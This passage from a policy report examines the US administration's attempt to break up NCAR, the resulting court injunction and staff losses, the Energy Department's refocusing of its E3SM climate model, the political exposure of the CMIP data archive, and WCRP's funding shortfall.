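The dispute with Colorado cannot fully explain the plan. The budget office wrote its memo almost four weeks before Trump attacked Polis, and Vought had been working towards a break-up before then. Trump had threatened Colorado over Peters as early as August 2025, so the dispute could have influenced the planning too, but the documents that have come out so far show that officials disliked NCAR's climate research itself. The litigation continued after Polis halved Peters's sentence in May 2026 and ordered her release. Most likely, the budget office already wanted to break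 up NCAR, and the dispute determined when it acted and perhaps how fast.

Even on that reading, the case shows that political exposure can come from disputes unrelated to a center's research. NCAR's partners abroad could have followed American science policy closely and still had no reason to think about a county clerk's prison sentence. NCAR also could not have protected itself by doing better work, since nobody had complained about its work on the supercomputer.

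### Losing staff before anything moves

On the day of the ruling, UCAR still ran the supercomputing centre and nothing had been handed over. It had nonetheless lost a good number of people:

| Where they worked | Departures | Period | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing laboratory that works directly with the supercomputer | 8 | December to April | at least 4 cited UCAR's uncertain future |
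| Other laboratories and facilities, most of which use the supercomputer | 16 | since the end of January | similar reasons |
| Community Programs division | 9 | since the call for comments | some cited the restructuring |

These figures come from UCAR's statements to the court. Some of the 33 people would have left anyway, and UCAR had an interest in linking as many departures as possible to the transfer. The loss of the eight specialists is still serious, because so few people know the system. UCAR estimated that finding and training a replacement would take between six months and three years, depending on the post. Three posts in the team that advises users were empty, and support had become noticeably worse.

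An engineer who can keep a supercomputer running has other options, and she has more choice if she leaves before finding out whether her employer will lose the facility. If she waits, she may be looking for work at the same time as all her colleagues. The people with the best prospects elsewhere have the most reason to go first, and they are often the ones the centre most needs. The employer then struggles to replace them because applicants have read the same announcement. Those who stay have more to do, and in this case they also had to prepare documents for the handover. One employee at the Wyoming centre told his manager that he intended to look for another job because of the uncertainty, and three others were thinking about leaving.

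A believable threat is enough to cause these effects, even if the government never carries out its plan or lacks the legal power to do so. Officials can therefore weaken an institution with little effort by announcing such a plan, whether or not they intend to.

Losing the centre could also lower UCAR's credit rating and make borrowing more expensive. UCAR holds service, software and engineering contracts for the facility, and would owe half of the remaining value of one of them if it ended that contract early.

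American courts issue preliminary injunctions only to prevent harm that money cannot repair later, and Jackson accepted the loss of expert staff as harm of that kind, which helped UCAR win. But an injunction against the government cannot bring back an engineer who has taken another job, and it gives the remaining staff little certainty because it lasts only as long as the case. Waldman (2026), in *A judge said the Trump administration can’t dismantle a weather research center*, raised the possibility that the damage was already done. UCAR's interim president, Eric Barron, said that the centre could continue its work "without interruption". That was true of the machine, but the team that runs it had already lost staff.

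### What the legal structure protected

UCAR's independence gave NCAR protection. The government could not dismiss the staff or order them out of the building, as NASA did with GISS. UCAR had its own contracts and property, so it could show a judge what it stood to lose. It could also hire lawyers and choose when to sue. It sued on 16 March, five days after its leaders met Ellis.

NSF still has power over NCAR under the same structure. It provides much of the money, can direct UCAR to give up the title to the Wyoming building, and can try to narrow what NCAR does under the agreement. UCAR's victory also rests on NSF's poor procedure. Jackson accepted that NSF might have reached the same decision after reading the comments, so the agency could start again, consider them, write down its reasons and order the transfer a second time. UCAR has prepared for this by arguing that an agency cannot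 end part of an award just because a new administration has new priorities. A federal court in Washington state accepted a similar argument in another case, but Jackson has not ruled on it.

### What the injunction leaves out

The injunction bars the government from stripping UCAR or NCAR of any "rights, resources, or responsibilities" related to the supercomputing centre. Some press accounts have described it too broadly, as protecting every part of NCAR.

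| Part of NCAR | Government's plan | Does the injunction cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming supercomputing centre | transfer to the University of Wyoming or another operator | yes, while the case lasts |
| Two research aircraft | transfer to another owner or location | no |
| Climate research and modelling | redirect to weather and space weather | no |
| Mesa Laboratory, the Boulder headquarters | close, with a possible sale | no |

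The Environmental Defense Fund sued NSF and the budget office on 20 August. It wants the court to stop the closure of the Mesa Laboratory and set aside the decision to end NCAR's climate research.

The fund's claim about climate research looks harder to win than UCAR's claim about the supercomputer. UCAR had a signed letter announcing a decision, whereas the fund relies mostly on memos and emails between officials. These are good evidence of what the officials wanted, but NSF can again reply that it has not taken final action. The fund must also show that it would be harmed itself, although it only uses NCAR's work. It cites a staff scientist who used data from NCAR's main climate model to study future temperature-related deaths, and a methane detector that it flew on one of NCAR's aircraft.

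The claim about the headquarters is simpler. Federal agencies must consider the effects on historic property before they approve a project, and the fund says that NSF invited offers to own the building without starting such a review. Stephenson reported for Boulder Reporting Lab that the laboratory is not on the National Register of Historic Places, but the fund argues that it qualifies for listing. A win could delay a sale but would not rule one out, because the law requires a review and leaves the final decision to the agency.

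UCAR has amended its complaint to ask for a permanent order. It also accuses the government of unlawfully delaying or ignoring its requests for records. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, have also sued over withheld records, according to Earthjustice's *National Science Foundation and White House Sued*. Just after the injunction, Wyoming Public Media (2026) reported that it was unclear whether NSF would appeal. In early September, UCAR's case was still in written pleadings, and the government's answer to the amended complaint was due on the 9th.

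Delay may favour the government, because UCAR's agreement ends in September 2028. If the lawsuits last until then, NSF could look for a new operator for all of NCAR without terminating the agreement. It would still have to follow the rules for choosing an operator and explain its choice. But engineers in Cheyenne deciding in 2026 whether to stay know the end date, and some may leave because of it.

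## Changing what a centre may study without closing it

The injunction that keeps the Wyoming supercomputer with UCAR does not cover NCAR's climate research. The White House wants NCAR to concentrate on weather, and it could get much of what it wants by changing NCAR's remit, without dismissing anyone. The same people would use the same computers to work on different questions.

Changing a centre's remit suits governments because it needs no vote in Congress and attracts little notice. It is also hard to challenge in court, since funders normally choose between research topics. Governments have changed the remits of their AI institutes too. Anyone can look up a centre's budget or head count, but to detect a remit change, an outsider has to know which experiments the centre would otherwise have run, and centres seldom publish a list of those.

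### How the White House sorted NCAR's work

In the draft memo of November 2025, budget office staff argued that restructuring NCAR would make it easier to align with the administration's priorities, according to Martinez (2026), in *Documents Show Real Reason Why the White House Wants to Break Up*, an analysis of the court filings for the Union of Concerned Scientists. On 17 December, the day after Vought announced the break-up, the staff went through NCAR's laboratories by email and sorted them. Zhang (2026), in *Inside the White House Plans for NCAR*, quotes what they wrote:

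| Part of NCAR | What officials proposed | Reason they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Applied research, weather and computing laboratories | defend | water forecasting, AI and other computing tools |
| Climate research at the Climate and Global Dynamics Laboratory | act against | "directly supports" agreements such as the Paris accord |
| Atmospheric chemistry laboratory | defend (one official), act against (another) | useful for weather and fire forecasts; informs emissions rules |
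| Wyoming supercomputer | keep under another operator | an asset, to "refocus" away from climate |
| Solar observatory in Hawaii | keep under another operator | space weather research |

The officials used "defend" to mean that they could justify an existing laboratory as part of a planned Energy-Water Security Initiative, which would study how water problems threaten energy production. The White House requested $100 million for NSF's share of this programme in fiscal 2027, but the House's proposals gave it no specific amount. According to Martinez, Brian Stone, then NSF's acting director, replied that many of the activities the officials had picked out "already track with what we consider aligned".

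The emails do not make clear whether "action" against a laboratory would mean closing it, moving it to a university or giving it new work. NCAR had already taken a small step on its own by renaming its Climate and Global Dynamics Laboratory the "CGD Laboratory" to remove the word "climate", according to David Lawrence, a senior scientist there (Undark, *Earth Models Can Predict the Planet’s Future, But Not Their Own*).

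### The laboratory on both lists

One budget official counted the atmospheric chemistry laboratory among NCAR's "policy aligned functions" because its research helps with weather, fire weather and water modelling. A colleague replied that the office was acting against the laboratory because it "investigates greenhouse gases and other chemical processes related to climate change" and its findings inform emissions rules that the administration opposes.

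Both officials described the laboratory correctly. A chemist who studies how wildfire smoke spreads and reacts needs much the same instruments and computer code as one who studies methane. The first official asked whether forecasters could use the laboratory's work, the second asked whether regulators could, and both can. The government could forbid the laboratory's staff to study greenhouse gases, but it would probably also lose some of the expertise behind the smoke forecasts.

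Longer-range forecasts raise the same difficulty. Martinez points out that the memo also targets an NCAR programme on predictability, which works mainly on forecasts a few weeks to a few months ahead, between the ranges of weather forecasts and climate projections. Yet the Energy Department, under the same president, was asking its own modellers to do more work on forecasts in that range.

### More money and a different purpose at the Energy Department

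The Energy Department's model is the Energy Exascale Earth System Model (E3SM). "Exascale" refers to computers that perform a quintillion calculations a second. The department also uses these computers to simulate nuclear weapons. E3SM grew out of an early version of NCAR's community model. The two groups split, and the department launched its own project in 2014 to use its faster machines and study energy. Lawrence Livermore leads the work.

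The Department of Energy's *Biological and Environmental Research FY 2026 Congressional Justification* states that any E3SM "activities involving climate are terminated". The statement appears in the column for fiscal 2025, a year Congress had already funded. Read literally, it means that the department had ended the climate work without waiting for Congress. Undark, however, treated the statement as a proposal.

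The sentence is probably not literally true, and is better evidence of what the department wanted than of what it had done. In the same column, the department described its research on clouds and airborne particles as mostly finishing in 2025. A year later it used almost the same words about 2026, so the research had evidently not finished. E3SM's scientists were also still running climate experiments in November 2025.

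The request would have cut nearly three-quarters of the budget line that pays for E3SM and the department's other Earth system models. Congress instead raised that line by 8% in the spending law that President Trump signed in January 2026. *Multiple science agencies escape Trump’s proposed cuts* (Zhang, 2026) describes the law. The later figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Biological and Environmental Research FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

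| | 2025 law | 2026 request | 2026 law | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth system modelling | $109.3m | $30.0m | $118.5m | $29.0m |
| All Earth and environmental sciences | $369.2m | $87.8m | $430.0m | $89.4m |

Modelling would have received less than the requested $30 million, because the department planned to fund what remained of its atmospheric and ecosystem research from the same budget line. The three activities together had about $221 million in 2025, so the combined cut would have been about 86%.

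Congress set the amount, but the department still had wide discretion over how to spend it. The department says the 2026 money pays for detailed regional modelling of how the Earth and energy systems affect each other, with AI methods that support its Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

Peter Caldwell, who leads E3SM, described the change in the project's newsletters. In *From the PI November ’25* (Caldwell, 2025), he wrote of "a period of great change as we sync up with DOE's changing priorities". The team had set up new groups for AI and for predictions from a season to a decade ahead. In *From the PI, February ’26* (Caldwell, 2026), a month after the spending law, he wrote that the project "continues to reorganize around DOE's new priorities". By *From the PI, May ’26* (Caldwell, 2026), the goals had settled on predictions from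 weeks to years ahead, inventive uses of AI and more direct help for the department's energy mission. Caldwell added that the workforce "hasn't changed much".

E3SM had a larger budget line and nearly the same staff. By the usual measures it was the healthiest of the four American groups, but its purpose had changed the most.

E3SM's *Decadal Vision (2026–2035)* (2026) makes the new purpose formal. Its main goal is to predict conditions three months to ten years ahead, so that energy and water managers can plan for events such as droughts, storms and heat waves. The plan mentions neither climate change nor CMIP. The department accepted it in June, and the project's next phase is due to start in May 2027.

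These predictions are useful and scientifically difficult, but they differ in kind from the projections that most people associate with climate models. A prediction starts from the observed state of the ocean, land and ice and runs forward a few years, while a projection runs for decades under an assumed path of emissions. Different emissions paths lead to nearly the same warming over ten years, so a ten-year prediction is little help to anyone weighing emissions policy.

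Part of this change predates the administration. Caldwell wrote that the department had been pushing E3SM towards AI and shorter-term prediction "for several years", which means the push began before 2025. The project's long-term plan now has no stated place for climate projections alongside them, which seems to be new.

### What E3SM is likely to give CMIP7

E3SM's *CMIP7 Data Request*, an internal planning page, says that for the previous phase of CMIP the group routinely ran the DECK, one or two future emissions scenarios, and experiments that change one influence on the climate at a time. Those single-influence experiments help scientists work out how much of the observed warming is due to greenhouse gases.

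Before the change of government, E3SM (2024) committed to the full DECK for CMIP7. It did not plan to run the whole Fast Track, but thought it would probably run a medium-emissions scenario several times, along with some carbon cycle experiments.

In November 2025 Caldwell still listed runs for CMIP7. The team was preparing a control run with its new high-resolution model and planned to follow it with a historical run. In May 2026 the team was running experiments for HighResMIP, a comparison of high-resolution models within CMIP. *From the PI, Sep ’26* (Caldwell, 2026) is mostly about planning the next phase and does not mention CMIP7.

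E3SM will therefore probably submit some or all of the basic set and some high-resolution runs. The medium-emissions scenario is more doubtful, because none of the newsletters from November 2025 to September 2026 lists it and it does not fit a plan that stops at ten years. If the group drops it, E3SM will still be listed as a CMIP7 participant, and the gap will become visible only when someone collects projections for the IPCC and finds one fewer American model than last time.

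### Who should choose the questions

The administration argues that elected governments set the priorities for public research. In its 2027 budget, the White House proposed to "stop wasting" the Energy Department's research money on climate change and to spend it instead on biotechnology and AI-enabled modelling of the Earth and energy systems. The administration also argues that some centres had drifted from science into advocacy, as in Vought's charge of "climate alarmism". NSF's leaders had a more practical worry, expressed in private, that NCAR might be "too large and complex to be nimble" when an administration's priorities change.

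The claim about priorities is serious, because research money is public and someone has to decide how much goes to climate, fusion or crop genetics. E3SM exists because the Energy Department decided that its priorities differed from NCAR's.

Adam Sobel, an atmospheric scientist at Columbia University, takes the opposite view. In *Cuts, evictions, and job losses*, Sobel (2026) argues that American science succeeded because scientists rather than politicians largely ran the systems that fund it and carry it out. This is a good argument for letting scientists judge which proposals are best, but a weaker one for letting them also decide how much the country spends on each field.

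A better reply is that Congress is elected too, so the president's priorities are not the only ones with a democratic mandate. Congress rejected the cut to Earth system modelling, and a standing law in the U.S. Code requires the department's Office of Science to carry out research in "climate and environmental science". For 2027, a House committee would give the Earth and environmental programmes $370.1 million, four times the request, and supports the department's modelling, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). But the standing law ties the research to the department's energy, environmental and security missions and does not require anyone to simulate the year 2100. The department could argue that predicting next year's droughts meets the requirement. If Congress wants E3SM to produce long-term projections, it would do better to say so in the spending law.

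The charge of advocacy is much weaker. In the emails that Zhang and Martinez quote, no official identifies a false result or a scientist who campaigned on NCAR's time. They object that the research supports the Paris accord and informs regulation, which shows that other people use it. The same officials wanted to keep water forecasts, which also inform decisions. The emails confirm, almost word for word, the "push to get rid of science that can be used to regulate" that Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, had described to Undark.

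Many scientists reply that nobody can separate weather research from climate research. When the break-up became public, Katharine Hayhoe of Texas Tech University listed NCAR's hurricane flights, radar development and weather models alongside its climate model, according to PBS's *Trump administration moves to dismantle national climate research lab in Colorado*. The chemistry laboratory shows that these scientists are right about people, instruments and code. Their argument is less convincing for experiments, because a group can use the same model to simulate ten years or a hundred, and a funder can pay for one and refuse the other. Yi Yao, a researcher at ETH Zurich who has used E3SM to study irrigation, told Undark that it would be "very difficult to fully exclude climate" from such a model, but accepted that some studies do not use it for climate predictions.

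### Influencing the answers

If a government stops funding research on a question, other countries can still answer it. If it influences the answer instead, people may rely on the result without knowing that anyone interfered. The clearest evidence of such interference concerns official assessments, which summarise research for policymakers.

In July 2025 the Energy Department published a report by scientists known for their scepticism about climate change. They concluded that warming from carbon dioxide "appears to be less damaging economically than commonly believed". As Eos recounts, the report came out as the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, the legal basis for many emissions rules. In August the American Meteorological Society listed "five foundational flaws" in the report. In September the National Academies,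 which advise the US government on science, concluded that the evidence behind the 2009 finding was "beyond scientific dispute". James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, called the Academies' review a "blatant partisan act".

In April 2025 the administration also dismissed all the scientists working on the National Climate Assessment, the country's periodic review of climate change. In December it asked the people who wrote the Energy Department's report to write the next assessment. A government can choose a report's conclusions by picking authors for their known views, even if nobody edits the text afterwards.

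None of these cases involves an order to a modelling centre to change a simulation's result. Such an order would also be risky in CMIP, because outsiders can compare one model's output with dozens of others. A missing projection has a milder effect. It doesn't make any of the remaining numbers false, but it can shift the range slightly, and scientists judge uncertainty partly from the spread between models.

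Officials have also tried to control how scientists describe their work. UCAR is suing over restrictions on speech that also kept its leaders from communicating with their own employees, according to the complaint summarised in Hill Heat's *UCAR Sues Trump Administration For 'Unconstitutional, Arbitrary, and Capricious' NCAR Breakup* (2026). A local newspaper cited by Undark reported that Lawrence Livermore had instructions to reword or remove terms including "climate change" from its public material. The laboratory declined to comment.

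Rules like these make a change in what a centre may study harder to detect, though they do not alter data. In November 2025 Caldwell described a large set of E3SM runs with low, medium and high climate sensitivity (how much the model warms when carbon dioxide doubles). In May 2026 Caldwell described what look like the same runs as "3 different tunings" of the model. A reader in another country can't tell from the newsletters whether E3SM has dropped some climate research or only stopped calling it climate research.

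## What happens to the data archive when a host government steps back

The Energy Department pays for the American part of ESGF as well as its own climate model. Lawrence Livermore held CMIP's only archive for the first three phases, but by November 2022 ESGF had more than 30 nodes (participating data centres) in 17 countries, according to Durack and Mizielinski's *CMIP6* (2022).

An archive like this needs stored files, an index of where they are, rules that keep them comparable, and staff to maintain it all. If a government stops paying, some of these fail before others. For example, another country may already hold copies of the files, but only the original staff may know how to repair the software that checks them.

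### Three copies under one department

By 2021 Livermore held the whole of CMIP's third phase, about 1 petabyte from the fifth and 90% of the sixth. In 2022 the department asked for copies at two more of its laboratories, Argonne in Illinois and Oak Ridge in Tennessee, to make the archive more reliable and to put the data close to those laboratories' powerful computers. The work was urgent because the service contract for Livermore's storage hardware was due to end that September. *Automated, Reliable, and Efficient Continental-Scale Replication of 7.3 Petabytes of Climate Simulation* (Lacinski, Liming and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team copied the data.

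The team had to copy 7.3 petabytes, in nearly 29 million files, from Livermore to both Argonne and Oak Ridge. The network could have carried the data in about two weeks, but Livermore's file system could supply only about 1.5 gigabytes a second, so each full copy would take 58 days. The team therefore sent most files out of Livermore only once, to Argonne, which passed them on to Oak Ridge much faster. When Argonne closed for maintenance, the files went to Oak Ridge first.

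A short program split the job into 4,582 transfers and submitted them to Globus, a file-transfer service run by the University of Chicago. For each file, Globus calculated a checksum (a short code derived from the file's contents) at both ends of the transfer and sent the file again if the two differed. The copying took 77 days, from 15 February to 3 May 2022.

The team recorded 4,086 faults. Most transfers had none, while one had 410. Globus resolved most faults by retrying, but some needed a person to fix them. Some files could not be copied from Livermore because their permissions were wrong. An attempt to speed up the file system made it unstable, and scanning one very large directory used up a computer's memory. After the main transfer, an automatic task checked daily for new data to copy.

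Livermore's node shut down on 29 July 2025. CMIP attributed the closure to hardware at the end of its life, not a political order. It had announced the closure months earlier, originally planning it for May, and promised that "no data loss will occur" because Oak Ridge and Argonne would hold all the data.

Keeping copies at three laboratories protects the collection against a fire or a failed disk. It gives much less protection against a political decision, because all three answer to the same department. One instruction from Washington could close the Oak Ridge and Argonne nodes on the same day. An archive of AI test results would face the same problem if all its copies were under one government.

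The transfer also shows that if Livermore had received only five weeks' notice, as GISS did, and no earlier copies had existed, it could not have sent out even one full copy of its collection.

### A year with two search systems

Users had more trouble with the index than with the storage. In the old design, several nodes each ran their own index, and each search queried all of them. *The Next Generation Earth System Grid Federation* (Kumar, 2025) reports that the indexes took a lot of work to maintain, had security weaknesses, and gave search results that varied with which nodes were online.

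ESGF was building a replacement, but the American nodes moved to a different index before the replacement was ready. The German, French and British nodes stayed on the old one. ESGF (2025) warned that from 28 May a dataset missing from one search might turn up in the other. CMIP suggested that users keep both web addresses on hand. A researcher who didn't know about the split could easily have concluded that a centre had never run an experiment, when its files were intact on a disk in another country.

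ESGF expected the interim to be short. CMIP first gave July 2025 as the launch date for the new system, then August 2025, then May 2026. The system could accept CMIP7 data in June 2026, although CMIP had expected centres to start publishing in late 2025. A shortage of staff and money is a more likely cause of the delay than American politics. CMIP did not blame politics in its announcements, and the redesign had begun in 2020. In April 2025 CMIP also stopped accepting new data from the sixth phase so that it could "redirect scarce resources" to the seventh.

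The new design has two complete catalogues, both on commercial cloud servers. The Energy Department is responsible for the western one and Britain's Centre for Environmental Data Analysis (CEDA) for the eastern one. A shared stream of messages updates both when a centre publishes or withdraws a dataset (OSGeo, *ESGF Next Generation*, 2026). If the department switched off its catalogue, people could still search the British one, and ESGF could set up others. This reduces political exposure, and the two governments achieved it without a treaty or much money.

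The archive still depends partly on the department. A centre needs an account with either the American or the European sign-in system before it can publish, and each has its own rules. In June 2026 CORDEX, a project that coordinates regional climate simulations, listed two Canadian centres under the western catalogue, and they would have to switch if the department withdrew. Kumar's plan also relied on a department service to register a permanent identifier for each model's results from each experiment. ESGF would need to find another registrar, though several organisations do this work.

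### What American sites do for CMIP7

Harvey's March report left the department's role in CMIP7 open, and the evidence since then is clearer for search than for storage. CMIP's guidance lists search pages for CMIP7 at Livermore and Oak Ridge, as well as in Germany and Britain. Data have also been arriving. At a November 2026 session announced in EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026), scientists discussed results from simulations already submitted or on the way.

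Lawrence Livermore (LLNL) kept a search page after its own node had closed, since a search page doesn't have to sit next to the data. It had once planned for the American nodes at all three laboratories to hold copies of CMIP7, but it is uncertain whether any of them now does so on a large scale. CORDEX's list described Oak Ridge's node as "planned", with no simulations yet. That list covers regional data, so it is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that Oak Ridge was still getting ready in June.

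Storing everything would be a big commitment. According to CMIP's *Climate Data Node Operations Team (CDNOT)*, the Fast Track experiments alone should produce 6 to 10 petabytes, and the whole phase should produce more than 80. The sixth phase produced about 16 petabytes, not counting duplicates.

The department's work on standards has outlasted the Livermore node. Joseph (2024), in *USGCRP and DOE climate activities*, lists what the department was supporting shortly before the change of government:

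- software called CMOR, which helps centres write their output in the required format;
- the shared collection of forcings, and some of the forcing datasets in it;
- a collection of observations for checking models;
- part of a new system for evaluating models quickly.

A user found the fault in the ozone data in February 2026, and CMIP told the centres that the discussion was on a web page belonging to Livermore's model comparison group. CMOR's developers released new versions that spring. So people were still maintaining these tools more than six months after the node closed.

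That group, known as PCMDI, is small, with 16 staff listed at Livermore in August 2025. One of them, Durack, had worked on both the forcing collection and the 2022 transfer, and has since moved to a state government job in Western Australia. The laboratory has lost his knowledge, but the project still has it because he sits on the CMIP Panel.

The team that coordinates ESGF's nodes has one leader at Livermore, one in Germany and one in India. It could carry on without the American, but all of its work depends on volunteers or on money for particular projects. If the department stopped paying altogether, the likely effects would be:

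| Part of the archive | What would probably survive | What ESGF would lose or have to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Stored files | data with copies outside the US | data held only on American nodes |
| Index | the British catalogue | the western catalogue and its sign-in system |
| Standards | the written rules and existing software | corrections and new versions |
| People | node managers in other countries | developers at Livermore and Oak Ridge |

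The loss of developers and new software versions is easy to overlook because the old software keeps working until a centre reports a bug and nobody is there to fix it.

### What the United States would give up

Harvey reported that the United States gave 1 petabyte of data and gained 15. Download records show a less extreme but still lopsided exchange. *CMIP6 data usage* (Lavoie, Carreric and colleagues, 2026) found that users in the United States had downloaded about 11 petabytes, five times as much as American centres had published. That puts the American contribution nearer 2 petabytes than 1.

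Harvey's figure of 15 petabytes is the amount of data Americans could use, whereas the download records count a file every time somebody downloads it. On either measure, Americans get several times as much data from the archive as they contribute. France and Germany publish at least three times as much as they download.

These ratios make a good argument for staying in CMIP, but they exaggerate what the United States would lose by closing its nodes. The data are public, so a researcher in Colorado could still download them from Germany, but she would lose a nearby copy large enough to analyse as a whole. Moving 15 petabytes would take about four months at the speed data left Livermore in 2022.

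Keeping CMIP7 data out of the country matters most for projects that need huge amounts of data at once, such as training AI models, which the administration says it wants. Durack told Harvey that it "really hurts your intention to have a big data pool for your AI tools". The government would also have less say over how everyone formats and checks climate data, since the people who maintain the tools make many of those choices.

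### Copies under a second government

European data centres have begun to make the copies that the 2022 transfer did not provide. The German Climate Computing Centre in Hamburg (DKRZ), which calls its part of the work "US-Backup", is working with European partners to copy up to 1 petabyte of CMIP6 data that only American nodes hold. In its report for the year to October 2025, DKRZ described this as a way to keep the data available, without mentioning politics. Schwägerl (2026) reported in *Why Germany is building an ark for US climate data* that scientists in Germany were preparing to move vast amounts of American climate data to Hamburg because they feared the Trump administration might meddle with it.

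A foreign copy helps against tampering as well as deletion. If someone altered a file on an American server, researchers could detect the change by comparing the file's checksum with that of the Hamburg copy. They would still have to find out which version was correct, because centres also change files for good reasons.

Disk space is probably a bigger obstacle than copying speed. Copying one petabyte would take about eight days at the rate Livermore managed, but DKRZ's 5 petabytes of disk space for CMIP data are full. The centre has moved most of its CMIP6 collection into long-term storage and is removing rarely used files from its disks to make room for CMIP7.

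No site holds all of CMIP6, and the federation has fewer spare copies than its size suggests. Kumar put the collection at about 16 petabytes, or 27 with duplicates, so the duplicates come to about 11 petabytes. Even if every duplicate were of a different dataset, about 5 petabytes would exist in only one place. The true amount is probably higher, because nodes tend to copy the same popular data.

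In early 2025 DKRZ, in Hamburg, suffered a major data loss that affected regional simulations based on CMIP's fifth phase. Nothing suggests a political cause. After a long recovery effort, about 20,000 datasets, more than 200 terabytes, were still missing because no other node had copies. CORDEX (2025) asked researchers around the world to search their own disks for files they had downloaded.

The German loss and the Livermore closure both show why data that must not be lost should be kept on at least two sites, under two governments. Three copies in the United States protect against a disk failure, but all of them are exposed to the decisions of one government. A single copy in Hamburg is outside Washington's control, but a disk failure could destroy it. Duplicating a collection of more than 80 petabytes in this way will be expensive, so someone will have to decide which results justify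 the expense.

Some nodes in other countries are not secure either. CORDEX lists a Danish node whose storage depends on funding and an Italian node that will not move to the new system. CMIP is asking institutions with spare storage to join.

### Rescuing what the government removed

ESGF had years to prepare for the closure at Livermore, but users of other American climate data had much less warning. *All the climate info that disappeared under Trump* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the administration deleted hundreds of federal datasets in 2025. The administration also took down all five editions of the National Climate Assessment, stopped updating a database of the country's costliest disasters and sidelined climate.gov, NOAA's public information site.

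Volunteers and non-profit groups saved much of this data. Public Environmental Data Partners, a coalition that preserves federal data, started with the datasets that seemed closest to deletion and those that people said they needed. It could not save everything because the government has thousands of datasets. Climate Central, a science non-profit, launched its own version of the disaster database.

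Former staff of climate.gov, led by Rebecca Lindsey, are rebuilding it as climate.us. By January 2026 they had raised around $200,000 from the public. That would help pay for a website, but not for the writers, programmer and data specialists who used to work on climate.gov full-time. Federal scientists had also checked the old site's articles as part of their jobs, and Lindsey wasn't sure that enough of them would volunteer to do this for an independent site.

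Storage can be expensive too. ESIP (2026), a network of Earth science data specialists, noted that keeping copies at several commercial cloud sites can cost 10 to 30 times as much as using an institution's own data centre. Google and Amazon host part of CMIP6 for free but don't guarantee that they will keep it.

Private groups cannot copy the authority of a government report. Andrew Dessler, who organised a review of the Energy Department's 2025 climate report, told Harvey that a report from a scientific society would not have "the same leverage or gravitas" as a federal one. The old National Climate Assessments are still available, but no private group can issue the next one in the government's name.

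### Why a saved copy is not a service

Climate data need corrections long after publication. When a centre finds a mistake, it withdraws the dataset, records the reason and publishes a new version. Other nodes may still hold copies of the faulty files, and CMIP strongly recommends that they take these off public servers. A copy that someone saved in 2025 and never updated will still contain every mistake found since. It may look sound, because a checksum can confirm that a file hasn't changed but can't show whether its data are correct.

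Incorrect labels are another problem. Lavoie and colleagues found that users had downloaded about 780,000 CMIP6 files, roughly 1 petabyte, whose labels broke the project's rules. Research groups then wrote separate programs to fix the same errors. CMIP7's automatic checks should prevent much of this, but someone has to update the checking software when the rules change.

DKRZ's *Replication and Syncronization* describes copying as a continuous process that includes checking incoming data for errors introduced during copying or at the publishing node. Without this process, a backup becomes more outdated with each correction.

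Data can also become hard to find even when it is safe. CMIP is keeping the files from its third and fifth phases but has no plans to add them to the new index, and users may have to get them from separate systems in Britain or Germany. An archive that loses its staff would probably decline in this way, with its files intact but fewer people able to use them over time.

Researchers without much storage or a fast connection would suffer first. Many of them use the European Union's Copernicus service, which lets them select one region or period before downloading. Lavoie and colleagues found that countries in the Global South were more likely to use Copernicus than ESGF, probably for this reason. But Copernicus offers only a small selection of CMIP6, including 43 monthly variables and 7 daily ones. A hydrologist who needs any other daily variable has to go to the full archive. A rescued petabyte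 of data is little use to her unless someone is paid to help her extract the few gigabytes she needs.

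## How one country's withdrawal reaches the coordinating bodies and the IPCC

The bodies that coordinate climate research spend little, mostly on meetings, small offices and travel. WCRP, which oversees CMIP, hoped for at most 950,000 Swiss francs (about $1.2 million) in 2026. GFDL spends that much in about nine days. But small bodies can be very exposed politically, because one government can easily end up paying for half of their work.

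### What WCRP expected to lose

In May 2025 WCRP's scientific committee met in Paris to plan for 2026 without knowing whether its largest funder would pay. WCRP's *Financial Landscape And Opportunities* gives the two forecasts that the committee worked from, in thousands of francs:

| Funder | Best case | Share of best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Global Change Research Program | 457 | 48% | 0 |
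| World Meteorological Organization (WMO) | 320 | 34% | 208 |
| Individual countries | 150 | 16% | 150 |
| Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission (IOC) | 23 | 2% | 23 |
| Total | 950 | 100% | 381 |

The US Global Change Research Program coordinates climate research across federal agencies and is best known for the National Climate Assessment. The money for WCRP seems to have come through NSF. WMO and UNESCO's IOC are two of WCRP's three co-sponsors.

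WCRP's worst case was 60% below its best. It thought it "highly likely" that it would lose the American money, so it budgeted for the worst case and added CHF 163,000 from its savings. Its research groups had asked for a total of CHF 1.24 million, and it could afford about 38% of that. The committee moved its 2026 meeting online, and the secretariat gave up almost all travel, training and new equipment.

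CMIP itself lost little from this. The WCRP project that includes CMIP asked for CHF 125,000 and was due to receive 65,000, of which 20,000 was for a separate working group. CMIP can manage with less because most of its support comes from elsewhere.

The cuts matter more for work that has no other funder. WCRP's Academy, which helps scientists find climate training, asked for CHF 135,000 and was to get about half. In Paris the committee's chair, Tim Naish, warned that WCRP could not keep funding the Academy's support office if WCRP's finances stayed as they were, according to WCRP (2025). The Academy's survey had found that most people looking for training were in poorer countries, while most providers were in richer ones.

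WCRP (2026) reported the outcome after the committee's online meeting in April. The US grant was gone and WMO had reduced its contribution, though WCRP did not publish the new amount. The forecast had therefore been right about the largest item and at least roughly right about the next largest. However, WCRP's savings were about CHF 260,000 higher than it had estimated, and New Zealand was providing new money. The committee left the 2026 budget unchanged but expected the savings to cover much less of the gap in 2027.

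### How concentrated the funding was

Economists measure how far a few firms dominate a market by squaring each firm's market share and adding up the squares. The same sum works for a body's funders:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one funder's share of the year's income, as a fraction. H is 1 with a single funder and 1/n with n equal funders, so 1/H gives the effective number of funders.

For WCRP's best case:

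H = 0.48² + 0.34² + 0.16² + 0.02² ≈ 0.37, so 1/H ≈ 2.7

WCRP listed four sources of income, but its funding was as concentrated as if it had fewer than three equal funders. This calculation counts the contributing countries as one funder, but even if their CHF 150,000 had come from a hundred countries, the effective number of funders would have risen only to 2.9.

In the worst case, H rises to 0.46 and the effective number falls to 2.2. WMO would then provide 55% of WCRP's income, so losing the United States would leave WCRP more dependent on WMO.

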